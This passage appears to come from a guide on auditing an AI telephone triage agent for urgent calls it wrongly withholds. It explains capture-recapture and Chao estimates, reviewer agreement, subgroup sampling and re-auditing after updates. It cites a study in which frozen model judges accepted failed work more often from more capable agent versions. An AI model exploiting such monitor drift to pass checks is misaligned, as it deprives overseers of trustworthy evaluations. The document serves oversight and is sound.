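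The absence of a visit is even weaker evidence. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which 131 people had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on seeing no sign of a clot during follow-up. This was a reasonable compromise because the definitive test is invasive, but a small clot can dissolve without treatment and never show up in the records. Similarly, a clinic that relied on outcomes would count the agent's decision as correct if a caller needed care but happened to recover without it.

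A search of the local hospital's records will miss any of the clinic's dropped callers who go to a hospital in the next county or die at home. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* analyses breast cancer data in which 191 patients were lost to follow-up. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving out people whose condition nobody verified tends to overstate a test's sensitivity.

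The only reliable way to check on callers who hung up on the agent is to ring them. If 400 of the kept-back calls ended that way and included eight of the 20 drops, a nurse who rang all 400 callers and reached 60% of them would find about five of the eight. She shouldn't assume the other 160 callers were fine, because a person in hospital is less likely to answer the phone. Staff should ring the same day if possible, both to help the caller and because people forget what they wanted.

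### Estimating the total from the overlap

Each of these methods misses some requests that were wrongly kept back, but the overlap between two methods can help estimate how many. Biologists developed this technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that the second model's ranking leads nurses to eight drops in a month, that hospital records lead them to ten, and that four are on both lists. The hospital records found four of the ranking's eight, or half. If they also found half of all drops, their ten must be half of the total, which is therefore 20:

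total ≈ (8 × 10) / 4 = 20

The two lists contain 14 different dropped requests, so about six more are on neither list. The estimate takes little extra work, since the clinic would already have both lists.

This estimate works only if appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other. Someone with dramatic symptoms may be more likely both to be flagged by the model and to go to hospital. If that raised the overlap from four to six, the estimate would drop to 13. The overlap can also be too low. If the clinic compared hospital visits with repeat calls, people who went straight to hospital would have no reason to ring again. With an overlap of two, the estimate would be 40. The estimate also leaves out callers whom neither method can find, such as those who tell the agent little and never come back.

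Chance also affects the estimate when the numbers are this small. Even if the two lists are independent, the overlap will be three or five nearly half the time, which gives an estimate of 27 or 16. The clinic could combine several months to reduce this error, as long as the agent didn't change during that time.

With many methods, the clinic can use an estimator by the statistician Chao. It takes the number of drops that exactly one method found, f₁, and the number that exactly two found, f₂, and estimates the number still missing as

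f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If eight wrongly withheld requests were found once and four were found twice, about 8²/(2 × 4), or eight, would remain unfound. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that this kind of estimate tends to be too low, so the clinic should treat it as a minimum.

Reviewers of legal and scientific documents can use Chao's estimator to decide when to stop reading. This worked well and saved effort in simulations in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), but it needed a special way of choosing documents. The estimator relies on some documents turning up more than once, which can't happen when reviewers read down a single ranked list.

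A related calculation estimates what share of drops are of a kind nobody has seen. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered* (2026) divides the number of software defects seen exactly once by the number of encounters in the sample. If five of the clinic's 14 known drops were each the only one of their kind, up to about 5/14, or 36%, of drops would be of kinds not yet on its list. The clinic then shouldn't rely much on its seeded cases, which cover only the kinds it knows. This assumes the 14 are a random sample of all drops, which is doubtful because unusual kinds are probably harder to find.

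### When reviewers disagree

All these methods require someone to decide whether a call needed a clinician, and experts often disagree. In a review from the Florida Department of Children and Families, reviewers thought 51 hotline reports needed an immediate response, while the hotline's staff had chosen an immediate response for only 27. If the clinic's auditors were similarly stricter than its nurses, the number of "drops" could double without any change in the agent.

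When drops are this rare, even small errors by reviewers can greatly inflate the estimate. If a nurse wrongly calls 1% of routine calls urgent, a sample of 300 will produce about three false drops and an average of 0.66 real ones. The clinic would then estimate that it had over 100 drops. A second nurse should therefore read every call that the first one flags, without knowing the first one's opinion, and a doctor should settle any disagreements.

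Percentage agreement can be misleading when few calls are flagged. Two nurses who each flagged three of the 300 calls, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of them. Stamatis and colleagues report 97% agreement between clinicians, which is more convincing because clinicians confirmed a risk in nearly a quarter of those conversations. The clinic should report how many of the flagged calls both nurses flagged.

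The clinic should also allow for the possibility that the nurses are wrong when they disagree with the software. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an AI agent that triages readings from patients monitored at home. Two physicians re-examined 17 cases that the agent had rated far more urgent than most of the original reviewers had, and each supported the agent in 88% to 94% of them. The sample was small, but it included real concerns, such as a trend over several days that no single reading would show. When the second model ranks a call very high and a nurse dismisses it, it is worth paying $5 for a quick second opinion.

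### Privacy and the cost of looking

An audit exposes private conversations to more people. Stamatis and colleagues used conversations without identifying details, from users who had agreed to share their data for research. This protects users, but those who agree may differ from those who don't, and nobody can ring back a person whose name has been removed. The clinic can instead have its own nurses review identifiable calls, since they already handle patients' records, and give the supplier only anonymised examples. It should also tell callers that staff check recordings.

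Nurses' time limits how much the clinic can review. In September, Stamatis and colleagues sent clinicians any conversation that the model had flagged at least once in four checks, unless the safety classifier had already caught it. The clinicians couldn't keep up, so in December the researchers required three flags. They could defend the change because clinicians had found no failures among the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags. A clinic that raises its threshold without such evidence may miss some of the requests that were wrongly kept back.

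For the example clinic, reading the top 400 calls and 300 random ones from the rest would cost $3,500 a month. If nurses rang back the 16 callers whose requests were found to be wrongly kept back, in time to prevent the harm, the clinic would avoid $80,000 in costs, using the earlier figure of $5,000 each. Planting calls and checking hospital records would cost extra, but the clinic could do these every few months instead of monthly.

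### Checking each group of callers

Suppose that 1,000 of the clinic's 10,000 calls come from people with accents the agent handles poorly, and that 20 of those calls are urgent. The agent's overall miss rate would still be 10% if it missed eight of these 20 calls (40%) and 12 of the other 180 urgent calls (7%).

A random sample of 300 kept-back calls would include only about 30 from this group, too few to reveal the problem. If the clinic instead read 300 of the group's roughly 900 kept-back calls, it would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the eight drops. It should do the same for people who use an interpreter, have a speech impairment or call through a relay service for deaf people. To calculate the overall miss rate, it must weight each group by its share of all kept-back calls, or the groups it sampled heavily will count too much.

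The clinic may already have records of a patient's language or disability. Accent is harder to identify, but the clinic can use the number of times the agent asked the caller to repeat something as a rough guide. This would miss callers whom the agent misheard without noticing.

Planted calls can cover the same groups. The test programme that CMS describes includes calls in Spanish, Cantonese, Mandarin, Vietnamese, French and Tagalog, and checks the text telephones used by people who can't hear. But 50 calls divided among six languages is only about eight each, and even if all eight succeed, the true miss rate could be as high as 31%. The clinic needs about 50 calls per group to lower that limit to 6%. It can then pool the results for an overall figure, but it shouldn't add up the separate upper limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining them exaggerates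 the risk.

Translating an English script isn't enough, because a planted caller who speaks textbook Hindi wouldn't test whether the agent understands informal or imprecise requests. Mittal and colleagues' simulated users in India mixed Hindi with English, misspelled the names of medicines, or knew a pill only by its colour and shape. Some used a phrase that literally means nausea but can also mean feeling generally unwell.

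### Repeating the audit when the agent changes

Washington State's child-welfare agency, DCYF, reviewed a random sample of its hotline's decisions in 2016 and again in 2020, using many of the same questions. The team met for three days for the second review, so a repeat audit need not be a large project. An AI agent needs auditing far more often than every four years, though, because the supplier may replace the model several times a year.

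The clinic can't assume that its second model will work equally well on the new version's mistakes. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three unchanged model judges assess 35 versions of a coding agent whose true results were known from software tests. The judges' error rates varied by version, and the judges accepted failed work more often when it came from more capable versions. Correcting their verdicts with error rates measured on an older version raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

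If the second model found 80% of the old agent's drops, it may therefore find only half of the new agent's, and the clinic would see fewer drops and think the update had helped. Li recommends checking the current outputs of both versions on the same tasks. The clinic can do this before the update by replaying last month's recordings to the new agent. The clinic already knows of 180 urgent calls that the old version handed over, so it can see whether the new version would keep any of them back. Nurses then need to read only the other calls on which the two versions disagree.

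A replay can't show how callers would have answered the new agent's questions, and calls that both versions misjudge won't appear among the disagreements. The clinic therefore needs a fresh random sample of kept-back calls and new planted calls after the update. It should repeat both when the supplier changes the speech recogniser or the agent's instructions.
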